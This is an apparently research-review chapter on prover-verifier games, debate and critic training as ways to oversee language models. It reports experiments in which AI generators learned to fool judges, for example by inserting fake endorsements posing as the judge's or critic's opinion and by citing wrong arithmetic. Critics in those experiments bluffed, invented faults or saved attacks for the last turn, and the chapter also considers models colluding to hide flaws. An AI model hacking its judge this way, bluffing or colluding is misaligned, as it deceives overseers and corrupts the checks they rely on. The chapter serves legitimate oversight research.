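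OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives examples of the sneaky solutions. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round of this training, the sneaky generator correctly worked out that Shawna is 9 but claimed that 5 × 9 = 36. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, made Shawna 15, and correctly calculated 5 × 15 = 75. The verifier can catch the first error by checking the arithmetic, but to catch the second it has to compare each step with the question.

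### Verifiers and human readers after training

Kirchner and colleagues measured the verifiers' robustness by training new generators, in the sneaky role only, against verifiers from five rounds. The attacks used three rewards, including one based only on the verifier's score. They generally needed more training steps to succeed against later verifiers. When verifiers had a hundredth of the generator's pretraining computation, no attack on those from after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

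When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the generator's size, measured in computation, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. A verifier the same size as the generator did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a generator can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, but they had not tuned the training for each size, so they cannot rule out poor settings as the cause.

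Seventy-five contractors then judged solutions, with 45 seconds for each, to test whether those that a small verifier could check were also easier for people to check. They made almost 16,000 judgements. As the rounds progressed, they judged the helpful generator's solutions faster and more accurately, until these were about as easy to assess as the original model's. No human had rated solutions for clarity during training, so the benefit carried over from the small verifier. The test left out every problem for which the sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong, about a third of the total in each round, so it provides little evidence about the easiest and hardest problems.

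People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as the rounds went on. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the trend.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried the game without roles. They trained the generator only to earn a high score until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then added its solutions to the verifier's examples and started again. This is ordinary judge hacking followed by retraining the judge. It generally made verifiers harder to exploit in the same way, but did not always make them harder for generators trained on the other rewards to exploit. Human accuracy did not improve significantly in the same flawed pilot.

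### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found that training a model to write solutions that others can check made it less accurate than training it only for correct answers, a loss they call the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies in that experiment as 60% with training for checkable solutions and 80% with training only for correctness, a tax of 20 percentage points. OpenAI says the model trained for checkable solutions kept half of the improvement that training for correctness alone produced.

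The more accurate model also had a drawback. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. Contractors made nearly twice as many errors on them as on solutions from less heavily optimised models. A developer who relied on people to check the answers would have had fewer mistakes to find, but the checkers would have been more likely to miss them.

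Kirchner and colleagues note that their method may exaggerate the legibility tax, because the generator had to solve the problem and convince the verifier in the same text. It might have been more accurate if it could first work the problem out in any form and then write a clean explanation. They proposed having a separate model write the explanation.

### A separate translator

Kim and Lee tested this proposal. They trained a *solver* only to produce correct answers and then left it unchanged. A second model, the *translator*, rewrote the solver's solution so that a verifier could check it. The translator had to keep the solver's final answer in its faithful role and argue convincingly for a wrong one in its sneaky role.

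Completeness now requires the verifier to accept a translation whenever the solver's answer is correct. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translator has to present a wrong answer, and a sound verifier rejects it. Kim and Lee prove that every equilibrium of the verifier-first game has a faithful translator and a complete and sound verifier, and that any such combination can form an equilibrium.

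The argument is by contradiction. Any faithful translation earns more than any unfaithful one, so a translator that changed the answer could always improve its reward by restoring the original answer. If some wrong proof could fool the verifier, the sneaky translator would switch to it, and the strategies would not have been an equilibrium. But the argument assumes that a perfect verifier is available and puts no limit on the verifier's abilities. In practice, the verifier is weaker than the solver and may not be able to recognise every wrong proof.

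Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from 2023, as the solver and translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the verifier. They tested accuracy on 1,024 grade-school maths problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, which is enough to explain why almost no accuracy was lost, but does not show that the translations were easier to check. Kim and Lee did not test the translations with human readers, and report only that they became shorter and more structured. The sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had improved.

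The 35-point gap between the solver and the ordinary game may not be entirely due to the legibility tax. Kim and Lee say another main reason for the generator's poor accuracy could be that, in their version of the ordinary game, it could not reason before it wrote its proof. Faithfulness covers only the final answer. A translator can reach the same answer by an argument the solver never used, so the translation is evidence about the answer but not about how the solver found it.

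### Wrong steps and misleading critics

In *SPC* (2025), a sneaky generator changes only one correct step of a solution into a subtly wrong one, and a critic has to detect the error. The winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser −1. This automates the work of inserting bugs, which McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to do for CriticGPT.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, use deception to train the generator instead of the verifier. The generator solves a maths problem and then receives a critique without knowing whether it is meant to help or mislead. A helpful critic points out the mistake in a wrong solution, while a misleading critic invents a mistake in a correct one. The generator earns reward for keeping a correct answer or repairing a wrong one, and the misleading critic earns reward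 for making it abandon a correct answer.

After two rounds, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 85.3% to 86.8% on GSM8K and from 49.4% to 51.7% on 500 competition problems. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, gained less than a point on each. These tests involved no critics, so the generator cannot have gained merely by recognising which critic it was facing. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the second-round improvement to the trained misleading critic, whose false objections were harder to dismiss.

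### Known answers and unfamiliar generators

All of these language-model games depend on known answers. Kirchner and colleagues needed them to label the verifier's examples and to reward the generator in both roles. Without labels, a sneaky generator might write a correct solution by accident, and the verifier would then learn to reject it. Kim and Lee gave the sneaky translator the correct answer so that it could avoid producing that answer. Expert scores can replace an answer key, as they did when DeepSeek trained its proof verifier, but only if experts can grade the work.

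A developer could train the verifier on problems with known answers and use it on problems without them. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a verifier trained on varied subjects would generalize this way, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test this. They also labeled solutions by the final answer alone, so the verifier is trained to accept a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning.

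Even where answers are known, training covers only the wrong solutions that the sneaky generators found. Kirchner and colleagues limited their definition of soundness to generators of the same model family, and still say there is no simple way to test a verifier against all of them. A failed attack shows only that one training method found no exploit within a given number of steps. Hammond and Adam-Day point out a related gap between minimising a verifier's average error, which is the usual goal of training, and minimising its worst error. The worst error matters here because a generator trained to fool the verifier will search for it.

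Modern models can reject many deliberate falsehoods without this training. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could question it for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6.1%), and 18 (9.1%) when the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model. The difference may be due to chance. The study tested only two ways of deceiving a verifier, and Sonnet had not been trained against Haiku.

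The same pair of models behaved differently when Sonnet was trying to answer correctly. The table shows the number of cases in which Haiku accepted Sonnet's first answer and Sonnet had never changed it.

| Questions | Correct first answers accepted | Wrong first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 101 of 151 (66.9%) | 7 of 47 (14.9%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set | 24 of 96 (25.0%) | 134 of 417 (32.1%) |

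On GPQA Diamond, acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by about 4.5. On the harder set, it multiplied them by about 0.8. Accepted answers there were correct slightly less often (15%) than first answers overall (19%), though the difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood. A sneaky generator could supply more wrong answers to such questions, but training on them might not give a small verifier the missing knowledge.

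Some checks have a guarantee that holds even for generators the verifier has not encountered. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule that must satisfy a list of requirements. If the schedule breaks at least one of 100 requirements, a correct check of a randomly chosen one exposes the problem at least 1% of the time, whatever argument the generator produces. A reviewer who carries out 90% of checks correctly would need the schedule to pass more than 300 random checks to keep the chance of accepting a bad one to 5%. The guarantee also requires a complete list of requirements and reliable records to check them against, which a reviewer of an unfamiliar scientific argument usually does not have.

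## Training the generator and its critic against each other

Most of the trained critics and verifiers described so far learned from an outside source of truth, such as an answer key, expert scores or planted errors. Debate is meant for questions where no such source exists, so the reward for both players has to come from the judge's verdict. Since 2024, researchers have tested this kind of training on questions whose answers they knew but did not use in the rewards.

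### One model in two roles

In 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a single model to play both generator and critic, with a different prompt for each role. In either role, the model first reasons in private and then writes a visible response. The other player and the judge see only the visible response. With one critique per solution, training repeats these steps:

1. The program picks at random whether to train the solution or the critique.
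2. To train the solution, the model writes several solutions to the same question and one critique of each. To train the critique, it writes one solution and several critiques of it.
3. A frozen judge votes eight times on each exchange, and the two players split the reward in proportion to the votes.
4. The algorithm updates the model using only the several responses from the turn it picked.

About half of each batch trains the generator and the rest trains the critic, but both halves change the same parameters. The researchers compare the final answers with an answer key to measure progress, but the key doesn't affect the rewards.

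### An earlier attempt with hidden stories

In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported that debate training made judges more accurate, after an earlier attempt by another researcher had found no significant gain. The 2024 debaters were copies of a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. They argued for assigned answers to questions about stories in the QuALITY dataset, and the judge could not see the stories.

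At each turn, the researchers sampled two speeches for the same side and estimated how confident the judge would be after each one. They trained the debater to prefer the more convincing speech, and trained this preference more strongly when the difference was larger. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had first fine-tuned on human verdicts because the original model agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

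Before this training, the debater won an estimated 31% of its debates against other versions of itself. Afterwards it won 67%, and the judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher. Consultants trained in a similar way convinced the judge 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the trained consultants seemed to quote fewer.

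Most of the benefit came from letting the judge see both cases side by side, and rebuttals added little. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, 75% after reading speeches from two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments, and 68% after hearing one consultant. Because the researchers assigned the answers, the experiment measured the judge's accuracy but not the generator's.

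### Measuring whether the judge can still tell

Kenton and colleagues let the generator choose its answer, so they could measure how often that answer was right. To measure how well the judge separated correct answers from wrong ones, they used the *Matthews correlation*. Let TP be the number of correct answers that the judge accepts and FN the number it rejects. Let FP be the number of wrong answers that it accepts and TN the number it rejects. Then

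Matthews correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The value is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the judge accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate. In the earlier example of a hundred answers, the judge at first accepted 54 of the 60 correct answers and 8 of the 40 wrong ones, which gives

(54 × 32 − 8 × 6) / √(62 × 60 × 40 × 38) = 0.71.

After the generator learned to fool the judge, the judge accepted 36 of the 40 wrong answers. The numerator of the correlation becomes 54 × 4 − 36 × 6 = 0, so the correlation is 0.

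A critic can also lower the correlation. If it persuaded the judge to reject 45 of the 60 correct answers and 36 of the 40 wrong ones, the correlation would be 0.19, even though the judge accepted only four wrong answers. The measure therefore detects judge hacking by either player, and the researchers treat a decline during training as the sign of reward hacking.

### What the critic added

The trained model was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions came from a private set of competition mathematics problems, half for training and half for testing. The judge model solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The generator started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it.

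| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on test problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge, with a critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Training on the answer key shows roughly how much a perfect judge could achieve. The share of the gap that the critic recovered is

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 = 45%.

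This percentage is imprecise because it is a ratio of two small differences. If the true peak with a critic were 73.7%, the lower end of its interval, the percentage would be 23%.

Results after the peak matter more, because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks and so cannot stop training at the right moment. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's Matthews correlation declined steadily. With a critic, the correlation held up for much longer, and accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there.

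Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that the peak is higher with a critic, but they warn that this figure is overconfident. They treated several attempts at the same question as independent, although twenty attempts at a very easy question reveal little more than one does. They also pooled runs with different settings. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seed, but of the four runs with a critic, three had different word limits for the critique and the fourth had a different prompt. The researchers say that these four varied about as much as the three seeds did.

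Training with a critic also used a learning rate four times lower, to keep the generator and critic stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator. A generator that changes more slowly may take longer to find the judge's weaknesses, which could account for part of the delay in hacking. A run without a critic at the same low rate would show how much.

Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge picked the better of two solutions, the generator hacked the judge faster than before. Requiring the generator to write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

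### What the generator learned without a critic

The generator learned to insert comments that posed as the judge's or the critic's own opinion. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The generator also adopted a very authoritative tone, relied on unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's parameters never changed, so this change was entirely due to what the generator wrote.

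In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The generator assumed that the secretary would always start the afternoon with letter 9 and that any of the first seven letters might still be in the pile, so it answered 2⁷ = 128. It then added a long series of endorsements, including "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws." Bob is the critic's name in the prompts, but this run had no critic. The judge repeated the argument and accepted it. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may receive it later in the afternoon after typing some of the others.

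A trick like this works on many questions, whereas each mathematics problem needs its own solution. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, training on the answer key carried over to new problems much less well, while training on the judge's approval was less affected. Kenton and colleagues conclude that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning to solve problems, so a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could affect the generator's behaviour on many others.

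### What the critic learned

The generator did not develop the same tricks when trained against a critic, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. Later it rarely did, even when prompted to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It behaved the same way when prompted to make the strongest case against the solution. The critic was rewarded only for rejections, and this affected its behaviour more than the instructions did.

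Some of the critic's objections were excellent. In one problem, the generator had to minimise a quantity that depends on the sum of three positive numbers whose product is 1. It found a lower limit of about 3.62 for the sum, assumed the numbers could reach it, and calculated a minimum of about 15.86. The critic correctly objected, in fewer than 100 words, that no three positive numbers satisfying the problem's conditions have that sum. The judge checked this and rejected the answer without finding the correct minimum, which is about 15.97.

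Other objections were quibbles, such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. These sometimes received a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. In another case, the critic objected that a correct solution contradicted itself, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic began writing much longer critiques and soon won almost every exchange, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Kenton and colleagues report that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. They therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for exceeding the limit, but did not restrict its private reasoning. Even so, critics used bold type and capital letters and insisted that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw. At 150 words they occasionally dominated the game, although the generator's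 accuracy remained stable.

The researchers think that with current models, a critic will exploit the judge's weaknesses unless the rules restrain it. A word limit is a cruder restraint than a penalty for invented faults, because it also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error at length.

Kenton and colleagues compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, because developers keep only the generator's first answer after training. This is reasonable as long as the lies hurt wrong answers more than correct ones. If the lies hurt both equally, the generator learns nothing from them. If correct answers are easier to attack, the generator learns to avoid giving correct answers.

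Two further runs suggest that the critic's knowledge was not the main limit. The researchers froze the generator and rewarded the critic for matching the answer key's labels, which it learned to do reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for leading the frozen judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge either was too inconsistent to give useful feedback or changed its verdict too rarely.

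### A weaker judge and the value of a reply

Kenton and colleagues made the judge depend more on the players by removing its private reasoning and limiting its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words. The judge's Matthews correlation declined fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when the generator could also write a rebuttal. The generator's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the generator was nearly as accurate under the weakened judge as it was under the normal judge with a critique alone. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

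The arguments were worse than these results suggest. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the question. Its valid points were nearly always about copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed. When the generator was allowed a rebuttal, it responded with capitals and accusations of its own, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without a rebuttal.

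A rebuttal lets the generator correct a false objection, but it also means the critic no longer speaks last. The experiment does not separate these two effects. Letting the critic speak again after the rebuttal would help separate them.

### Players told to mislead

The researchers also started some runs with a generator whose prompt told it to hide a subtle error and give a wrong final answer. At first it complied, sometimes clumsily, as when it wrote in a visible solution, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Accuracy started far lower than in ordinary runs but rose to a similar peak with training, and the generator eventually solved problems as if the prompt were absent. A critic protected the judge about as well as it did in ordinary runs.

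With the weakened judge, the researchers also tried misleading prompts for both players. They prompted the critic to defend wrong answers and attack correct ones. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge accepted many of them as real. Still, the generator's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate.

Solving the problem is probably the easiest way to win the judge's approval, at least at first, so the reward works against the instruction. The generator also learned to ignore the prompt when it was trained without a critic, which took roughly the first fifth of training, and then it began to hack the judge. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a goal learned in training may be much harder to remove than an instruction in a prompt.

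### Better answers from a judge that is getting worse

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of a concurrent experiment in which the generator improved even though the critic hacked the judge badly. The generator and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The questions were the harder problems from MATH, the set of competition problems that Xi and colleagues also used. The critic responded once in one version, while in a longer version the generator then wrote a rebuttal and the critic responded again.

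With the weak judge, the generator's accuracy rose in every condition. Both versions of debate produced a final accuracy between those from training on the judge's verdict alone and training on ground truth, as the researchers had hoped. But in the longer version, the judge became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. Critics had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version, they also learned to approve the solution in their first response and attack it in their last, when the generator could no longer reply.

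The researchers attribute this to the rules, under which the critic earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution and always spoke last. They suggest penalising the critic when the generator can show that an objection is spurious, or having both players write their final statements at the same time.

The generator could still improve because it learns from differences between its own answers to the same question. Suppose a harsh critique lowers the average score of correct answers from 0.9 to 0.3 and that of wrong answers from 0.6 to 0.1. A judge that accepts anything above 0.5 rejects them all, but correct answers still score higher than wrong ones, so training favours them. The training signal disappears only when the critic pushes every score to the same level. That may be why accuracy collapsed in the Google DeepMind runs without word limits, where the critic won almost every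 time.

The published curves come from a single random seed, so chance could explain some of the differences between conditions. The researchers also worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic. When they used the Qwen model itself as the judge, the conditions no longer differed clearly, because that judge was almost always right at the start. The same rejection of correct answers still appeared, but more gradually. Kenton and colleagues say the Qwen model had already nearly mastered these problems, which they think is why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The problems Kenton and colleagues used left more room for both players to improve.

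### Selecting answers instead of training

Training runs are expensive, and many settings can affect the result. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, used best-of-n selection as a cheaper substitute for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. With rebuttals, that comes to more than 50,000 texts and about $500 per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then judged each exchange with a single "yes" or "no", and the probability it gave to "yes" was the score.

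From one such pool, the researchers can calculate the effect of any amount of selection without generating new text. Rank the N solutions by score, from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest. If the generator draws n solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best, it ends up with the solution of rank r with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above r. The second is the probability that every draw ranks below r, in which case the solution of rank r was not drawn. With N = 50 and n = 1, each solution has a 2% chance. With n = 10, the top solution has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%, and the top ten together have an 89% chance.

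Unlike the generator, the critic favours the critiques that lead to the lowest scores. Suppose a solution has two possible critiques, which lead to scores of 0.8 and 0.2. A critic that picks at random gives the solution an average score of 0.5. A critic that draws twice at random and keeps the more damaging critique ends up with the second one three times in four, so the average falls to 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. The generator then selects among its solutions by these averages. This is the max–min formula of debate, with an adjustable amount of effort on each side.

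The main tests used 28 questions in three domains. Each question was chosen because Sonnet answered it correctly more than 5% but at most 60% of the time, which left room for selection to improve accuracy.

| Questions | Selecting by the judge alone | Adding a critic | Adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Approval rises, accuracy falls | Accuracy rises instead | Accuracy rises further |
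| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | Accuracy rises by about 20 points | Accuracy is higher | Accuracy is higher still |
| Formal proofs (miniF2F in Lean) | Signs of judge hacking | Hacking is reduced | Accuracy falls, approval rises |

The critic therefore stopped the overfitting on programming, where stronger selection by the judge alone had made the answers worse. The extra length of debates does not explain this. The generator also improved when given as many extra reasoning tokens as the longest debate used, but debate did better on programming and puzzles. On formal proofs, the extra reasoning helped more than debate did.

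Arcadia Alignment does not establish why the rebuttal hurt on proofs. One possible reason is that the judge answers in a single word without running the proof software, so it can only choose between two confident claims about what a command does, and the rebuttal lets the generator make the last claim.

### Why a stronger critic made little difference

Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of random ones left the generator's average accuracy almost unchanged in all three domains, but the effect varied by question. On five of the ten programming questions, stronger selection helped because the selected critiques contained a concrete input on which the program seemed to fail. On one question it did harm because even the best critics could not find such an input.

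One of these examples also shows that a critique can convince the judge with a wrong calculation. A program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a small network. For a walk starting at a centre point with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. One critique also calculated 6 and found no error there, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique calculated 4 and declared the formula wrong, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. The correct answer is 5, because the first step reaches one neighbour and getting from there to the other takes four steps on average, so the stronger critique was still right to reject the program.

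A comment published with the work separates two ways extra critiques can help. Averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques gives a steadier estimate of a solution's quality, and picking the most damaging critique adds adversarial pressure. In the commenter's follow-up analysis, averaging had a large effect, while picking the most damaging critique had almost none except on programming questions with a rebuttal.

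### Whether the critic has to learn

Arcadia Alignment found that a fixed critic with a suitable prompt is about as useful as an optimised one. If this holds in training, developers could save much of the cost of training a critic and avoid teaching it to hack the judge. However, Kenton and colleagues report that frozen critics gave results similar to or worse than no critic in preliminary training runs, and they conclude that the critic must train alongside the generator.

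Neither finding is precise enough to rule out the other. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the trained critic raised peak accuracy by about two points. A test on 28 questions would almost certainly miss an effect that small. Arcadia Alignment says its results do not settle whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful. The evidence against frozen critics is also weak, because it comes from preliminary runs that the paper mentions only briefly.

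The amount of optimisation is the most likely reason for a real difference. A frozen critic and judge together form one fixed scoring procedure. It may be much better than the judge alone, and selecting the best of 10 or 20 answers may not expose its weaknesses, but hundreds of training steps could. Reinforcement learning can also find a trick that works across questions, such as posing as the judge, and make it more common with every update, whereas best-of-n selection treats each question separately and can only choose among answers that the untrained model already writes.

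The fixed critics may also have differed in quality. Elasky and colleagues found that an untrained critic helps when it is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. Sonnet 4.6 had a large advantage over a judge that replied with one word, though letting that judge reason first changed little on the programming questions. The Google DeepMind model started out slightly worse than its judge at solving the problems, so an untrained critic of similar ability might have helped little.

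Noise is a third possible explanation. In the selection experiment, even the unoptimised critic's score was an average over 50 critiques of the same solution. In training, each solution received one critique and eight votes on it. If most of the benefit comes from averaging, a frozen critic will look far better in the selection experiment than in training.

In *RLAC*, a frozen critic became less effective as the generator improved, which is indirect evidence that training the critic matters. But a trained critic in debate can succeed by bluffing, which the *RLAC* critic could not do.

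A decisive experiment would train the same generator against the same judge with four kinds of critic:

| Critic | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| None | How soon the generator hacks the judge alone |
| Frozen copy of the untrained model | The value of having any opponent |
| Frozen copy from the end of an earlier debate run | The value of a skilled opponent that does not adapt |
| Trained alongside the generator | The additional value of adapting |

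All runs would need the same learning rate, word limits and number of generator updates, with several random seeds each. They would have to continue well past the point where the generator without a critic starts to hack the judge. Repeating them with several critiques per solution would test the effect of averaging.

If adaptation is what matters, both frozen critics should help at first and then fail as the generator learns which errors they miss, while the critic that keeps training remains effective. If skill is enough, the frozen copy from the earlier debate run should do as well as the critic that keeps training. If averaging explains the disagreement, even the untrained critic should match the others once each solution receives enough critiques.

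## What a correct verdict does not guarantee

The training experiments measured success by correct answers and correct verdicts, but a developer needs to know more than that before relying on a trained model. The critic may miss the same errors as the generator, or may have an incentive not to report them. For some questions, there is no clear error to find. A debater can also win with true statements that it chose for another purpose.

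### Critics with the same blind spots

If the critic and the generator have learned the same false claim from similar training data, the critic will not object when the generator repeats it, no matter how large the reward for finding errors is.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar the mistakes of different models are. They started from an older measure, *error consistency*, which counts two models as agreeing on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, then

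expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that are each 80% accurate would agree on 68% of questions by chance. If they agree on 84%, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), has the same form, but it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability a model gives to every option instead of only its first choice.

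An invented example shows the effect of the judge and critic making similar mistakes. Suppose the judge alone misses the flaw in 20% of wrong answers, and the critic also misses 20%. Assume that a wrong answer passes only if both miss the flaw, and that the critic never causes the judge to reject a correct answer. As in the earlier example, 60 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 54 of those 60.

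| Error consistency on wrong answers | Wrong answers that pass | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 97% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 92% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 89% |
| 1 | 20% | 87% |

In the last row, the critic misses exactly what the judge misses and adds nothing.

Adding more checkers helps little if they all miss the same wrong answers. Suppose every model in a family misses the same 10% of wrong answers, and each also misses a random ninth of the rest, so each misses 20% in total. Two such checkers together miss 11.1%, three miss 10.1%, and adding more can never bring the rate below 10%. If their errors were unrelated, three checkers that each miss 20% would together miss only 0.8%. Training can make this worse, because the generator earns reward for the wrong answers that all the checkers miss and so learns to produce more of them.

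Goel and colleagues found that model judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. Nine judges marked the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's, the higher its marks (average correlation 0.84). Accuracy explains part of this correlation, but after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

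Using a critic from another company may not prevent shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The data are from early 2025 and cover only multiple-choice questions. They also don't establish that a judge favours a model because the two are similar. To test that, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

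The generator and critic may share fewer blind spots in debate, because a critic searching for flaws can find an error it would have made itself. For example, the critics that Elasky and colleagues tested were better at checking solutions than at writing them. But much of the evidence on debate comes from experiments that use the same model as generator and critic, including those by Kenton and colleagues and by Arcadia Alignment. A direct test of shared blind spots would keep the generator and judge fixed and compare two equally accurate critics, one from the generator's model family and one from another.

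### Why a critic might stay silent

A critic that detects a flaw could still collude with the generator by not mentioning it, but the reward in debate discourages this. Suppose the generator's reward for a wrong answer is 0.9 if the critic omits the flaw and 0.1 if the critic points it out. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the critic gets 0.1 for omitting the flaw and 0.9 for pointing it out, and the generator has no way to make up the difference.

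This argument is weaker when the same models debate repeatedly and swap roles. If each stays silent about the other's errors, each gets 0.9 as generator and 0.1 as critic, for an average of 0.5. They would also average 0.5 if each exposed the other's errors, so collusion neither lowers nor raises their average score. Either model can punish a breach in the next debate, but they would need some reason other than the score to collude.

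Two models could have a reason to cooperate in a debate if both value some outside outcome more than winning, such as getting a program with a hidden security hole accepted. Developers can also create a common interest by accident. If they penalise both models for long debates, the rewards no longer add up to a fixed amount, and both models gain by ending early.

Sharing parameters matters if a single model plays both roles and aims to maximise their combined reward. That total is 1 whether or not the critic exposes the flaw, so even a slight preference for some other outcome could decide what the model does. However, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic on its own reward rather than the total. This reinforced its highest-scoring critiques, which favours exposing the flaw. Their training also ignored anything the model might gain in later debates. Collusion is therefore more of a danger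 when a model already has aims of its own and plans beyond the current debate.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that already misaligned models could easily collude. They propose to begin debate training before models are misaligned enough to collude. Developers could later run full debates on some of the trained model's work to catch undesirable behaviour. But a developer may not be able to tell whether a model is already inclined to collude, and so whether training started early enough for the proposal to work.

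The judge could collude too. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider a judge model that imitates human judgement and might deliberately misrepresent it to help the debaters. The fixed total does not prevent this, because it applies only to the debaters' rewards. They also note that copies of a model might coordinate without exchanging messages, since they reason alike and each could expect the others to make the same choice.

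### Questions without a decisive error

On some questions, a critic cannot win by pointing to one false step. Whether a city should build a tram line or add bus lanes depends on how much its residents value speed, cost and quiet streets. Two research plans may both be free of mistakes even when one is far more promising. In such cases, the judge has to weigh all the considerations together, which debate was meant to make unnecessary.

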